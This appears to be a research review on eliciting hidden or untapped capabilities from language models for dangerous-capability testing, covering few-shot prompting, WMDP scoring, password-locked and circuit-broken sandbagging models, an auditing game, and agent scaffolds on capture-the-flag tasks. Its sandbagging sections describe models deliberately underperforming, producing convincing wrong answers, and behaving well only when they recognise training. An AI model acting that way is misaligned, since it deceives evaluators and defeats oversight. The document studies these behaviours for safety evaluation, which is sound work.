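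Examples still help on tasks that need little reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) measured how four examples affect a model's ability to sort texts into categories, such as the topic of a news article. It reports F1 scores, which combine how many texts of a category the model finds with how many it wrongly puts there. GPT-5.2 is one of the newest models with published scores both with and without examples. When it reasoned before answering, the examples raised its score on news topics from 86.69 to 88.06. Its gains were somewhat larger on more subjective tasks, such as detecting sarcasm.

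Examples raised the much smaller Qwen3-8B's score on news topics by 7.75 points when it answered directly but by only 1.07 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have given this model most of the benefit it would otherwise have gotten from examples. On a different task, sorting questions by type, examples lowered its score by about 4%.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports the largest swings in scores. The study had five models sort 200 news articles, with zero to eight examples. The F1 scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

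- Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.5 with no examples to 86.6 with two, then fell to 55.3 with eight.
- Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.7 with no examples, 63.5 with two and 78.5 with five.
- Llama 4 Scout scored 87.7 with no examples and between 69.5 and 82.0 with them.
- GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite gained at most 5.2 and 3.6 points.

Some of these swings may come from marking errors. Dwivedi and Soni had to fix the program that extracted Llama 3.3's answers, which they say had deflated its scores by up to 206%, presumably meaning that the corrected score was about three times as high. They label only Llama 3.3's scores as corrected, and they cut every answer off after 20 tokens, so Llama 3.1's low scores could also reflect answers that the program failed to extract. Differences of a few points mean little because the test used only one sample of 200 articles.

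Together these studies make a fairly strong case against testing reasoning models only with few-shot prompts. They are weaker evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because nearly all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. For reasoning models, the amount of reasoning may well matter more than examples. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models 769 university-level questions about quantum science. Reasoning models scored markedly lower at the minimal reasoning setting, and even the low setting improved their scores substantially.

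### What a WMDP score measures

The most prominent public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists wrote its four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is close to it, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. In one version of the paper, the benchmark has 4,157 questions. The sets that researchers now use contain 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry.

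Li and colleagues score the test zero-shot. The model reads a question and its options, and its answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as the next token. If a model gives A 30%, C 20%, B and D 5% each, and the remaining 40% to words such as "The", its answer counts as A. This method doesn't penalize a model that tends to start with words instead of a letter, but it also prevents models from reasoning before they answer.

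Blind guessing earns 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 42.9% on the cyber questions in Li and colleagues' tests. Under this formula, it answered about 24% of them correctly without guessing.

The options can inflate scores further. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so someone who knows no biology could score 42% by always choosing it. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually right. The researchers found 172 questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. The model still got 39 of these right in every order when it was shown only the options.

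*Deep Ignorance* ran a similar check with three models and found 405 biology questions, 32% of the set, that all three answered correctly without seeing the question. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. Removing the 405 leaves a harder set of 868.

If the few-shot examples come from WMDP itself, a model might learn from them that long options tend to be right, which would raise its score without any gain in useful knowledge. Testers could check for this by also scoring the model on the 868 harder questions, or by writing new examples in which the correct option isn't longer than the others.

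Even an accurately measured score can overstate how dangerous a model is. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, used a different set of 3,773 four-option questions on biology and chemistry. Only 304 concerned specifically hazardous topics, and the models scored 3.8 points lower on those on average. Jin and colleagues treat a multiple-choice score as an upper bound on what a model could recall in answer to an open question, because the options act as hints.

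That bound holds only if the test accurately measures the model's knowledge. Jin and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't parse it, so a formatting failure could push the score below the supposed upper bound. Li and colleagues likewise say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. Their scoring method weakens this inference because it uses a single zero-shot prompt and allows no reasoning. A model that needs to work through a question about viral genetics might fail the test and still give useful help in conversation.

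AISI relies more on open questions than on multiple choice, partly because models can reach a correct option by ruling out the others, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. AISI also tunes the prompt for each model, because some models respond particularly well to examples and others do not.

Examples also affect these scores when they are given to the grading model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that solved examples and a chain of thought significantly improved the grader's performance. A change in score between two versions of an open-question test could therefore come from a better grader rather than a better-prompted model.

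### The few results for expert and hazardous knowledge

Published WMDP results rarely include a comparison of prompts. Li and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts for their question tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open coding model, gives one score per model for each subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry, and the Code World Model scored 78.1% and 64.6%. Neither paper shows how much a few-shot prompt would change the scores.

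Small effects would be hard to detect because the margins of error in the same report are about 2 points either way on biology and more than 4 on chemistry, which has only 408 questions. A gain like GPT-5.2's 1.4 points on news topics would be well within the chemistry margin. Testers can detect smaller effects by comparing the two prompts question by question, but they would have to publish those results for anyone else to check them.

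Outside WMDP, two expert tests cover domains close to those that matter for dangerous-capability evaluations. One, from *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), contains questions about images from the laboratory analysis of materials. On one difficult part of the test, GPT-4o's score rose from 52.17% with no examples to 73.52% with 16. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were inconsistent.

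In computer security, *SecQA* (2023) compared prompts with no examples to prompts with five. The examples helped Llama-2-13B-Chat and Zephyr-7B on the harder of its two question sets, while some other models struggled. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came close to full marks on that set, so the test provides little evidence of how examples would affect a strong model's score on harder security questions. There seems to be no comparable public result for dangerous biology.

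Some large differences between zero-shot and few-shot scores have causes other than the examples. In *LogicDiff* (2026), LLaDA, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked words, scored 22.0% on GSM8K with no examples and 70.0% with eight. The few-shot run also allowed 512 tokens of output instead of 256, so the model had more room to finish its reasoning.

The table shows the main comparisons, with the best few-shot score where a study tried several numbers of examples. The figures are percentages, except those for news topics, which are F1 scores.

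| Model and type | Test | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Difference | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | WebQuestions, factual questions | 14.4 | 41.5 | +27.1 | Yes |
| GPT-3, base model | LAMBADA, missing last words | 76.2 | 86.4 | +10.2 | No, the question format also changed |
| LLaDA, diffusion model | GSM8K, in *LogicDiff* | 22.0 | 70.0 | +48.0 | No, the output limit doubled |
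| Llama-3.1-8B, general-purpose | GSM8K, by Pushkin and colleagues | 67.3 | 80.3 | +13.0 | Partly, only the few-shot prompt encouraged reasoning |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to think step by step | GSM8K, by Pushkin and colleagues | 81.4 | 80.3 | −1.1 | Nearly, both prompts encouraged reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose | GSM8K, by Pushkin and colleagues | 88.6 | 87.6 | −1.0 | Nearly, few-shot is the best of 20 settings |
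| Mathstral-7B, maths specialist | GSM8K, by Pushkin and colleagues | 83.8 | 74.2 | −9.6 | Nearly, few-shot is the best of 20 settings |
| Twelve open models, average | GSM8K, in *TEMPER* | 80.9 | 74.9 | −6.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, reasoning model | *Absurd World* | 100 | 88 to 98 | −2 to −12 | Yes, but the score could not rise |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning before it answers | News topics, in *TextReasoningBench* | 86.7 | 88.1 | +1.4 | Yes |
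| Llama 3.1 8B, general-purpose | News topics, by Dwivedi and Soni | 52.5 | 86.6 | +34.1 | Doubtful, unread answers may have lowered the zero-shot score |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general-purpose | News topics, by Dwivedi and Soni | 90.7 | 78.5 | −12.2 | Yes, after a repair to the marking program |
| GPT-4o, general-purpose | Materials images, in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* | 52.2 | 73.5 | +21.4 | Yes, but it is the study's most favourable case |

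None of these rows measures hazardous knowledge. In the like-for-like comparisons, examples raised some scores and lowered others, so a developer cannot correct a zero-shot score by adding a standard amount. In the hypothetical case of the developer preparing a release, the model falls six points short of a threshold on a biology test. GPT-4o's result on materials suggests that examples could raise the score above the threshold, but Mathstral's result on maths suggests that they could lower it further, so the developer has to test the model both with and without examples.

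## Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning when a model hides a capability

Comparing a model's scores with and without examples is informative only if the model tries to answer well in both cases. A model that sandbags underperforms on purpose, and it may do so under every prompt the tester thinks of. Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning can both recover the lost performance. Published experiments have produced conflicting results about which works better, probably because researchers hid the capability in different ways and trained on different numbers of examples.

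A model can sandbag without having aims of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several other causes. A developer could deliberately train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident. An attempt to delete dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse openly may teach it to give poor answers instead.

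### Why researchers hide the capability themselves

Evaluators don't know an ordinary model's true score. If fine-tuning raises its measured score from 40% to 60%, they can't tell whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one, or whether a better method would have reached 90%. Greenblatt and colleagues add that researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had a capability and normal testing missed it.

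Researchers therefore take a model with a known capability and train it to hide that capability unless a trigger appears in the prompt. With the trigger, they can measure the score that a successful elicitation method should reach. If $l$ is the score while the capability is hidden, $u$ the score with the trigger, and $e$ the score after an elicitation attempt without the trigger, the attempt recovers a share of

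$$\frac{e-l}{u-l}.$$

If a model scores 20% without the trigger and would score 70% with it, a method that raises the score to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. If the recovered share is well above 100%, the method has probably also taught the model something.

### How password-locking works

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password as the trigger. For the task of writing computer programs, they went through five steps:

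1. They made a strong model by fine-tuning a version of Deepseek with 7 billion parameters on solutions written by GPT-4.
2. They made a weak model by fine-tuning Pythia-1B, which is much smaller, to imitate the strong one. Its programs usually fail, but they look like real attempts.
3. They built a training set in which problems without the password come with the weak model's answers, and problems with the password come with the strong model's answers.
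4. They trained a new copy of the original Deepseek model on this set. The result is a password-locked model.
5. They tried to unlock it without the password, by fine-tuning it on good solutions to other problems, and tested it on problems it had not seen.

If $x$ is a problem and $y$ an answer, the training set in step 3 is

$$\{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

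The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most problems with weak answers included a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to recognize the exact phrase and not just any extra sentence.

On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked maths solutions, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. This differs from one-shot prompting because the model trained on the demonstration many times.

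Eliciting the hidden capability on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program carries more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

They also trained the MMLU lock to withstand few-shot prompting. Every MMLU prompt contained one question with its correct answer, and the model learned to answer badly anyway when the password was missing. If few-shot prompting fails on this model, that is therefore weak evidence of how it would work on a model without such training. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they consider these models a poor test of prompting methods.

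The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their level with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

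Training on demonstrations from one part of MMLU or of a maths test usually unlocked the model's performance on the other parts too, even when each part had its own password.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning for cases where testers can recognise a correct answer but cannot write one. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, then repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked much less well in maths, where the locked model so rarely got a problem right that there was little to reinforce.

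### Five examples in the prompt, or four in the training data

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. In one part of the study, the prompt gave the models an incentive to answer incorrectly and told them to do so, with no lock in their weights. The researchers then either added five correctly solved questions to the prompt or fine-tuned the model on four. All the solved questions came from MMLU, so neither method could give the models answers to WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

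The table gives accuracy on WMDP and the change in percentage points. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Told to underperform | Change with five examples in the prompt | Change with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | +33.6 | +24.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | +7.9 | +43.4 (LoRA) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | −0.4 | +8.6 |
| Mistral-24B | 24.8% | −4.8 | +33.9 |

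Putting five examples in the prompt recovered much of Qwen3-32B's hidden performance, but little or none of the other three models'. Fine-tuning improved performance in all four. Because the models had been instructed to fail, these results don't show how much examples would help a model without that instruction.

The Qwen3-32B results are also weaker evidence for prompting than they appear. After fine-tuning on only four examples, the model's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned it on sixteen examples, it averaged 64.1% and the variation almost disappeared. Prompting with five examples gave 63.8%, so the two methods performed about equally once fine-tuning had enough data.

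Llama-3.3-70B's score of 14.5% on WMDP is suspicious because blind guessing would score 25%. A model can score that low by recognising correct answers and avoiding them, although answers that the marking program cannot read would also lower the score. Avoiding correct answers may also explain why Mistral-24B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 16.5% to 6.4% when the prompt contained five solved questions. The examples may have made it better at identifying the correct answers, which it then avoided as instructed.

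### When the hiding is in the weights

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested versions of Mistral that other researchers had trained to hide a capability. Some were password-locked, so they answered differently when the password was missing. Others were password-locked and then circuit-broken, which means they were trained further to make their internal states differ too. This further training is intended to make the hidden capability harder to recover.

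The next table lists LoRA separately from fine-tuning on all the weights. It also adds prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply to commit it to stating the correct answer. "Instruct" marks the versions that started from a model trained to follow instructions.

| Version of Mistral | Five examples in the prompt | Prefilling | Fine-tuning, all weights | Fine-tuning, LoRA |
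|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 50.3% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 25.4% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

On the password-locked models, prompting with five examples did far better than fine-tuning. This is surprising given Greenblatt and colleagues' results, and it differs from the findings of Hofstätter and colleagues, who made these models. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective on password-locked models.

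The small number of demonstrations is the most likely explanation. Niyigaba and colleagues report using four for the models told to underperform, and they don't give a different number for the locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock performance on a multiple-choice test. Four would therefore be far too few to remove a lock from the weights, though four were often enough to weaken an instruction in the prompt.

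The locked models also differ in which prompts they were trained to resist. Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU model was trained to answer badly after a correct example. Niyigaba and colleagues don't mention such training for the Mistral models, so a prompt with five solved questions may have been unlike any prompt on which they had learned to fail.

On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did much better than five examples. Prefilling scored 60.8%, higher than either fine-tuning method, without changing any weights, so circuit-breaking did not defeat prompting in general on this model. On the circuit-broken instruct model, none of these methods scored above 34%. Niyigaba and colleagues don't report what any of the four models scored with the password, so the share of hidden performance that each method recovered is unknown, and a score of 57.8% could represent nearly all of it or much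 less.

The study's own method compares which attention heads work together when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags, then switches off the heads whose links weaken most. Combined with five examples, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's WMDP score from 22.4% to 39.0%. When the researchers also trained small adjustments to those heads on four examples, the score reached 62.9%, compared with 57.9% for LoRA.

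These methods require access to the model's internals, and testers with that access can usually also fine-tune the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes the same point about its own technique, noting that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden capability when testers have the weights.

### When the testers know less than the model

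It is difficult for testers to supply correct answers for fine-tuning when the model knows more than they do. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes a 2026 study of this problem by Ryd and colleagues. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers in maths, science and programming when instructed to. A second team tried to recover the model's real performance using much weaker models.

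Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered between 83% and 99% of the performance. Without verified answers, the team had to rely on weaker models, and fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B recovered only 40% in maths. Reinforcement learning with a weak model as the judge almost always failed, because the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing.

Used in sequence, the two methods recovered 88% to 99%, even with the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the supervisor. Fine-tuning first on the weak model's answers got the sandbagging model to start giving correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. But when the researchers gave the sandbagging model a way to tell training from real use, recovery in maths with the Llama supervisor fell from 88% to 36%.

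Jang and colleagues found that researchers can train models to resist attempts to elicit a capability with reinforcement learning, including on biosecurity tasks. But supervised fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden capability.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues set up a game in which the testers, unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, did not know which models were hiding a capability. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

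Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made by training Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tests unless a password appeared. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises in computer security, and its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. One overused double negatives, another sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing.

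In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, including few-shot prompts and sixteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text). The team classified only one model correctly. Prompting raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 8 points, which rightly made the team suspicious. But Cedar gained less from prompting than some honest models did, and the team said Cedar was the only model it would deploy.

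Even prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised an honest model's score. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the blue team could not use its trusted reference model to decide how large a gain was normal. Whether few-shot prompting raises a model's score is therefore poor evidence of whether the model was hiding a capability.

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a Claude model. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the password, and the team identified it correctly. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a security exercise. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

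Training on one demonstration also raised the scores of some honest models. The honest model with the double negatives gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was a sandbagger. The reference model, which the team knew was honest, gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. With these false alarms and too little time, the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

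Gains in honest models make it much harder to detect sandbagging. They matter far less for measuring how capable a model is, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model can use a skill whether it was hidden or overlooked. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing all underperformance may be more practical than identifying which models are sandbagging.

That advice is sound only if training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, rather than teaching it new ones. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration raised the scores of most models, including honest ones, to nearly 100%. Their opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves it had seen. Oak's gain of 35 points is also suspiciously large. The password improved its score by only 13 points, so by the formula above, training recovered about 270% of what was hidden.

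Some of these gains may also be luck, because the blue team used the test itself to pick the stage of training with the largest improvement.

Training may also work only narrowly, as it did with Oak. Training Cedar on one test improved its scores on most of the others, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found with their locked models, but training Oak on reasoning questions did not improve its performance on security exercises. Oak was already answering the reasoning questions more or less honestly, so the training had little to correct. A developer who fine-tunes on harmless tasks in the hope of unlocking dangerous ones could miss a model that sandbags selectively.

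Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals dropped to almost zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved.

### Would a model's own sandbagging be easier or harder to undo?

In all these experiments, models hid capabilities because researchers had built in that behavior or asked for it. A model might instead start sandbagging on its own, for example because it reasons that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. There are arguments for and against the results carrying over to that case.

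Hiding that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo because it is shallow. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, which researchers have usually added in a short round of training at the end. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that apply chains of simple functions to digits. Networks trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that learned it later, though the number was still small.

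In two of Greenblatt and colleagues' four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised its accuracy, which is another sign that the lock is fragile. The model could learn little skill from those answers, so the training may have just disturbed the lock. The strong answers are also unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had trained the model to produce them whenever the password appeared. A skill that a model has never practised this way could take many more examples to recover.

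Models that sandbag on instruction may be even easier to elicit. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes training methods that restored the performance of such models. The methods worked by weakening the models' general ability to follow system prompts, not by making them averse to sandbagging. This would not restore the performance of a model whose motive for sandbagging did not come from the prompt. The same researchers had trouble training sandbagging into a model's weights firmly enough to survive even weak attempts to remove it.

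A model that hides a capability for its own reasons could also actively resist training. Taylor and colleagues point out that it might answer well whenever it recognises training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to sandbagging afterwards. The fall from 88% to 36% in Ryd and colleagues' maths test illustrates this risk, although there too the researchers had built in the behaviour.

On the other hand, training a model to sandbag gives it an advantage. Cedar had learned directly how to imitate a weaker model and did not need to reason about when to fail or how badly. A model without that training might have to work this out for each question. It would probably make mistakes, and it might write down its plan where a tester could read it. In a practice round of the same game, a model trained on answers produced under instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional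 errors.

A model that sandbags during a test without having been trained to do so would also have had no practice at resisting particular elicitation methods. Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU model had learned to ignore a correct example in its prompt, but an untrained sandbagger would have to resist the influence of five solved questions without that preparation. Few-shot prompting could therefore work better on it than on a model trained to hide a capability.

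This second argument is mostly about how easily testers could notice the sandbagging. The first argument seems stronger on whether fine-tuning would remove it, and the high recovery rates from one or ten demonstrations probably overstate how well fine-tuning would work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The weak results from prompting are harder to extrapolate because they depend heavily on which prompts the researchers trained each model to resist.

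Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about the more ordinary case, in which a model underperforms because nobody has found the right way to ask. Their reason is that good answers may be much less readily available in such a model than in a locked one. One demonstration may unlock a programming skill that researchers recently hid, but it may do little for a laboratory skill that the model picked up from a few scattered documents and has never been asked to use.

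## Eliciting capabilities from agents

Few-shot prompting suits questions with short answers, but one solved example of an agent task can run to thousands of words. Testers therefore elicit capabilities from agents mainly in other ways, such as improving the scaffold, allowing more computation or supplying written procedures. In published experiments, the effects of these changes on scores have ranged from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 42.

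### How an agent test runs

An agent test needs a model, a scaffold, tools, a budget and a scorer. It runs as a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. The scaffold carries out the action in an isolated computer environment and adds the output to the model's context.
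4. The model reads the output and chooses its next action. This continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.
5. The scorer, usually a program, checks the result. It may compare a submitted string with the hidden one, or run tests on code the model has written.

Each part involves choices that can change the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, runs every model in the same scaffold with one graphics processor, eight processor cores and internet access. A run may last up to 10 hours and use up to 5 million tokens, and the agent can check how much remains. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token cached from an earlier step counts a tenth as much as a new one. A study that counts all tokens equally would report a different total for the same run, so token budgets from different studies are only roughly comparable.

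### What takes the place of solved examples

The closest equivalent of a solved example is a demonstration transcript, which records an agent's actions and their outputs on a similar task. A tester can put one in the prompt or fine-tune a model on many. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that the CTF-Dojo project trained agents on 486 transcripts of successful security exercises, which raised their scores by up to 11.6 points. The paper warns that a scorer that checks only the final string does not check how the agent found it. Training on transcripts that pass such a scorer can therefore reinforce lucky guesses and shortcuts.

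A written procedure, which developers often call a skill, gives general instructions for a type of task and may include scripts or reference material. Agents can also use notes from their own earlier attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Reflexion that reviews the outcome of its last action, writes down what it could have done better, and reads this note when it tries the task again.

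Testers can also automate prompt writing. An optimiser runs the agent on practice tasks, has a language model read the transcripts and rewrite the instructions, and keeps the versions that score best. GEPA (2025) works broadly this way. Agentic Context Engineering (2025) instead has a model add lessons to a growing set of notes.

Transcripts, written procedures and notes given to an agent can reveal a capability it already has or supply one it lacks, just as solved examples can. A transcript that shows how to call a tool lets evaluators see what the model can do with that tool, but a procedure written by a specialist may supply part of the skill being tested. Notes from an earlier attempt at the test task may contain the answer.

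### Post-training and scaffolding in METR's 2024 study

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the effects of post-training and scaffolding in 2024. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. In its simplest scaffold, which let a model run commands and code, GPT-4's base model solved 5±2% of the tasks with a few-shot demonstration of agent behaviour in its prompt. A version that OpenAI had post-trained solved 30±6% in the same scaffold.

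METR then added more tools and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose to 38±6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Post-training, by contrast, had produced about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work.

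The 5% is a weak estimate of what examples can do for a base model. METR spent only a day or two on the few-shot prompt and thought better results were likely possible, and these would reduce the apparent gain from post-training. METR also included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

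Two publicly available scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold when used with the same model. A tester who uses an existing scaffold without comparing it to alternatives could therefore underestimate a model's capabilities.

### The history of InterCode-CTF

Scaffolding had a much larger effect on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag security exercises that *InterCode* (2023) introduced. The exercises come from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site.

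*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest score of the four studies below. It also lists the earlier results, including those of Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind and of Abramovich and colleagues, who built a scaffold called EnIGMA.

| Study | Model or scaffold | Exercises solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
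| Phuong and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| Abramovich and colleagues, 2024 | EnIGMA | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Turtayev and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 | 95% |

These scores differ in model, scaffold, number of attempts and set of exercises. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. When they ran GPT-4 in the original scaffold, it again solved 40 exercises, but the smaller set raised its score from 40% to 47%. EnIGMA's 72 solved exercises would be at most 85% of the smaller set, so the change of exercises may account for more than half of the gap between 72% and 95%.

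Results for a single model on the same 85 exercises show the scaffold's contribution more clearly. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 exercises in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the new scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts when it also did the planning. The new scaffold thus added 36 exercises, or 42 percentage points, with half as many attempts. Using o1-preview for planning added only two more.

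The choice of model also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o in the new scaffold, the number of exercises solved fell from 81 to 71. In the original scaffold, with one attempt each, o1-preview solved 49, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o solved 26. A tester with only the original scaffold might have concluded that GPT-4o was poor at these exercises, although it could solve nearly all of them in the new one.

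The original scaffold showed the model only the first 500 characters of each output and its last five steps, and it stopped after ten actions. The new one kept the full history, allowed up to 30 turns, installed software that the agent had tried to use, and had the model write down a thought before each action. It also enforced a fixed output format, and the agent solved eight fewer exercises when the scaffold went back to the original way of reading the model's commands. Turtayev and colleagues considered the written thoughts the most important improvement, but they did not test the final scaffold without them.

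This probably explains much of the disagreement with METR. The InterCode scaffold lacked information that the model needed, so repairing it could improve performance a lot. METR started from a scaffold in which the model could already work reasonably well.

Some of the increase may not reflect greater skill. Turtayev and colleagues improved their scaffold over several weeks by reading its logs and reported results on the same exercises, so they may have fitted the scaffold to those exercises. They also suspected that some answers had appeared in the models' training data, because an agent sometimes submitted the hidden string from a different exercise. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving the exercises, it got nine right, although seven of these were probably easy.

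### Larger token budgets

An agent can also fail because it runs out of its inference budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested this with six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. All the models used one simple scaffold, which summarised earlier steps when the context became too long. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was correct.

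The table compares the budgets that testers commonly use with the larger ones in this study. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
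| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, presumably a relative increase.

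AISI's cyber tests show most directly how token budgets affect measured dangerous capabilities. On its 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the exercises were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also runs a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

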